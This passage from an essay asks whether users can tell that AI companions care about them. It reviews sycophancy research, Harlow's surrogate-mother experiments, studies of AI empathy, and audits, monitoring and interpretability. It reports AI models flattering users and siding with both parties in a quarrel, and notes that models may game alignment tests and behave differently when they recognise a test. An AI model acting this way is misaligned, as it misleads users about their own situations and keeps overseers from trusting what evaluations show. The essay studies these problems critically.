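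The objection therefore refutes the view that a person must verify care before feeling secure, but it does less to show that the feeling is justified. A baby who assumes care without checking is usually correct because, for most of human history, the people who kept getting up for a baby were nearly always relatives with a stake in its survival. In the terms of the calculation, the baby starts from a high probability of care. A user has no such grounds for confidence in a product from a company that earns money when she keeps using it. Even for babies, assuming care fails badly when the caregiver is dangerous, since children also become attached to parents who abuse them.

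How much this matters depends on what the user wants. If she talks to Claude for ten minutes to calm down before bed, reliable responses may be all she needs. But if she asks whether to stop taking her medication, she also needs the answer to be good for her, and she may not be able to tell whether it is.

### When pleasing and helping diverge

A warm reply is weak evidence that an AI system cares about its user when the most pleasing answer is also the most helpful. Cases where the two differ are more informative, and researchers have studied many of them in work on sycophancy.

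In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Users in trials had liked the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company later said the update could validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. A user who judged GPT-4o's concern by its warmth would have thought the updated model cared more than the previous one.

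Myra Cheng and colleagues found a milder form of the problem across the industry. In research first released in 2025 and published in *Science* in 2026, they found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with more than 1,600 people, participants who discussed a real quarrel of their own with a sycophantic model came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted the model more. The increase in trust is the most troubling result, because it undermines the hope that users will learn from experience which systems deserve trust.

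The comparison makes humans look a little better than they are, because much of the human data came from strangers judging strangers online. They had no friendship to protect, and a close friend might also have said "you did nothing wrong". But a friend usually knows the other person in the quarrel, or at least remembers last year's quarrel.

In a related 2025 study, Cheng and colleagues described moral conflicts to models from each side in turn. In 48% of cases, the models told each side, including the one at fault, that they weren't in the wrong. This is stronger evidence of sycophancy than a high rate of agreement, since a model might agree with someone who is right, but it can't be right about both sides.

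Training a model to be warmer may make it less accurate. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher (2025) trained five language models to be warmer and found that their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks such as answering medical questions and rejecting conspiracy theories. The warmer models were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Training the models to be colder didn't have this effect. The researchers used fairly crude training, and a provider that trained its model more carefully could probably make it both warm and accurate. But a model's unusual warmth gives a frightened user no reason to think its answers are safer.

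Disagreement can be better evidence of concern than warmth. Suppose that when a user proposes something foolish, a chatbot concerned for her good would object 80% of the time, and one disposed only to please would object 20%. A single objection then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability of concern from 50% to 80%. It would take about 68 warm replies to do the same. Objections are good evidence only while they are unpopular, because if users start to prefer chatbots that push back, a provider can train a model to object for show on small matters where nobody minds.

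### Harlow's cloth mothers

Harry Harlow's experiments at the University of Wisconsin are the hardest case for the view that reliable comfort is enough. In the late 1950s, Harlow took infant rhesus monkeys from their mothers within hours of birth and gave each of them two artificial mothers, one a bare wire frame and the other padded and covered in towelling. The infants spent most of their time on the cloth mother, even when only the wire one gave milk.

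The cloth mother also seemed to work as both a safe haven and a secure base. When Harlow showed the infants a mechanical bear that beat a drum, they fled to the cloth mother and clung to it, then calmed enough to look at the bear, and some went over to inspect it. In an unfamiliar room full of objects, they explored and came back to the cloth mother. Without it, many crouched, rocked and cried. By the standards researchers now apply to chatbots, this would be excellent evidence of attachment, much better than anything in the literature on Replika.

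The monkeys nonetheless grew up badly impaired. Harlow and his wife Margaret reported in the early 1960s that many sat staring or rocking, bit themselves and couldn't mate normally. Most of the females that did have young ignored or attacked them. The cloth mother had given them comfort but not what a monkey needs to live with other monkeys. The infants' attachment also didn't depend on kind treatment. In 1963 Leonard Rosenblum and Harlow reported that infants whose cloth mother sometimes blasted them with compressed air spent more time on her than other infants did on a harmless one.

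The isolated monkeys raised with cloth mothers apparently suffered less from lacking a mother that felt something for them than from lacking a partner that did things and whose behaviour they had to adjust to. The Harlows found that infants with cloth mothers developed fairly normally if they could also play with other infants, even for as little as twenty minutes a day. An infant monkey has no particular concern for its playmate's good, but it chases, wrestles and bites back. In 1975 William Mason and Gershon Berkson reported that movement alone prevented part of the problem, since monkeys raised with a surrogate that swung about didn't develop the rocking that was common among those raised with a stationary one.

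A chatbot does better than a cloth mother here because it answers. But a sycophantic companion chatbot stays agreeable almost no matter how its user behaves, whereas an infant monkey that bites too hard soon loses its playmate.

Most of the harm doesn't transfer to adult users. The monkeys had no other company while they were still learning how to behave with other monkeys, whereas a typical adult learned to behave with people decades ago and still has family, colleagues or neighbours. If twenty minutes of play a day protected an infant monkey, a user with ordinary human relationships has little reason to fear the same harm from an hour with Replika. The experiments give more reason to worry about people who use a companion in place of other people, and about children who might learn friendship mostly from a companion that accepts however they behave. Even for these groups the harm is unproven,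 because nobody has followed such children into adulthood.

### Empathy that people know is artificial

If users didn't mind an AI system not caring about them, it would matter less whether they could verify that it cares. Several experiments have tested whether people mind by changing who they think wrote a comforting message.

In 2024 Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak had people describe a difficult situation they were facing and receive a reply written by either another person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers labelled some replies falsely. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard if they thought a reply came from AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that when the labels were accurate, the two effects roughly cancelled out and people felt equally heard by both.

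Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) found a similar penalty when they labelled AI-written replies as human or AI. People found a reply more empathetic when they thought a person had written it, but the more they suspected that the person had used AI to edit it, the less empathetic they found it. People were also willing to wait considerably longer for a human reply when they could have had one from AI immediately.

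Rubin and colleagues divided empathy into three parts that correspond roughly to the different meanings of care. Cognitive empathy is recognising what someone feels, motivational empathy is wanting to help them, and emotional empathy is sharing the feeling. The AI label mainly lowered ratings of motivational and emotional empathy. People seem to accept that a chatbot understands them but doubt that it wants to help or feels anything.

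Later work suggests the penalty is smaller and less dependable. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), people rated relationship advice written by GPT-4 or by humans. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, labelling the advice as AI-written made no significant difference to the ratings. But another 288 people did not remember what the label said, so the researchers made it much more prominent in a second experiment with 500 participants. There, the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 on a five-point scale, and of emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08. Its effect on motivational empathy narrowly missed the study's strict threshold for significance.

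Who actually wrote the advice affected ratings of its overall quality more than the label did. In the second experiment, advice from GPT-4 averaged 4.05 and advice from humans averaged 3.46. However, Festor and colleagues used texts that earlier readers had judged especially human, and their participants rated advice meant for somebody else. People may care more about who wrote the advice when they have just described their own problems.

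*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes experiments in which participants chose between two decks of cards, truthfully labelled "HUMAN" and "AI". In the first study, participants imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died, then chose a deck and read a reply from it. Across four studies, people chose human empathy more often. But when they chose AI, they rated its replies as better than the human ones, more effortful, and more effective at making them feel heard.

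The human replies in the first two studies came from undergraduate research assistants, who each had to console people in 20 imaginary situations, twice, so it isn't surprising that ChatGPT wrote better ones. More interestingly, people kept choosing the human deck, perhaps because they expected better replies or because they valued the fact that someone had taken the trouble. The second explanation fits the example of the caregiver at three in the morning, since a clumsy message from a busy friend can be better evidence of care than a perfect one from a system that is never busy.

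Some benefits don't depend on believing that the listener cares, though. In one experiment that *Third-party evaluators* describes, people gained as much from disclosing their feelings in a 25-minute conversation whether they thought they were talking to a chatbot or a person. Expressing feelings may help regardless of who is listening. Someone who has used Replika for two years already knows it is artificial, so she would learn nothing new from a label saying so. These experiments mostly study first encounters, and they don't show whether doubts about care fade with familiarity or return when the user is distressed.

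### Checking a model's dispositions

Users cannot inspect a model's feelings, but specialists can investigate how it tends to act. They can read the principles that the provider trains it on, test its behaviour, or examine the computation that produces its answers.

Published principles are the easiest evidence of care to check, but also the weakest. A provider that publishes a document such as Claude's constitution makes a public commitment, so anyone can point out when a model falls short. But the document describes how the provider wants the model to behave, which may differ from how it does behave. OpenAI's Model Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic when the company released its flattering version of GPT-4o.

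Outside audits should do better, because the auditor doesn't profit from the user's trust. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the company's case for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic had argued that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursued aims the company didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' limited abilities made such harm unlikely. They weren't confident that the methods in Anthropic's report would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

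The review also shows how much an auditor depends on the company. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's own report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how much AI is speeding up research at the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could disclose the redactions, but readers still have to trust the auditor's summary of evidence they can't see. An audit therefore moves the problem of trust to someone better placed to deal with it, without removing it.

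A deeper difficulty with testing is that a good result, like warmth, is evidence of a good disposition only if a model without that disposition would have done worse. A social worker faces the same problem when a parent behaves well during visits. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game the alignment tests that companies report. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 summary of its research, that models are also increasingly able to recognise a test and adjust their behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

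An alternative is to monitor what models do in ordinary use, including the reasoning that many of them write out before they answer. AISI judged in May that existing oversight methods largely worked for the systems of the time but relied on features that might not last. By December, many of the properties that allow a monitor to catch an AI system misbehaving were weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). For users of companions, another drawback is that a person or another AI system would have to read their most private conversations.

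Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, could in principle answer the question most directly. If researchers could see whether a model endorsed a user's plan because it was sound or because the user wanted approval, they wouldn't have to infer this from the reply. But a complete account of how a model works has proved difficult to produce. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has turned towards safety research likely to be useful within about 18 months, partly because models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are promising, and Anthropic already uses them in some of its monitoring, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Even a perfect tool of this kind, which would show what a model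 was disposed to do and why, might not show whether the model felt concern for the user.

Most of this work looks for catastrophic behaviour, such as a model undermining human control. A model could pass every such test and still flatter a lonely man into leaving his wife. Concern for the user's good in everyday matters is easier to test. An auditor could describe the same quarrel from both sides, as Cheng and colleagues did, repeat this thousands of times with every companion chatbot on the market, and publish the results. A user can try a small version herself by opening a new chat with memory turned off, describing her latest argument as her husband would, and seeing whose side the chatbot takes.
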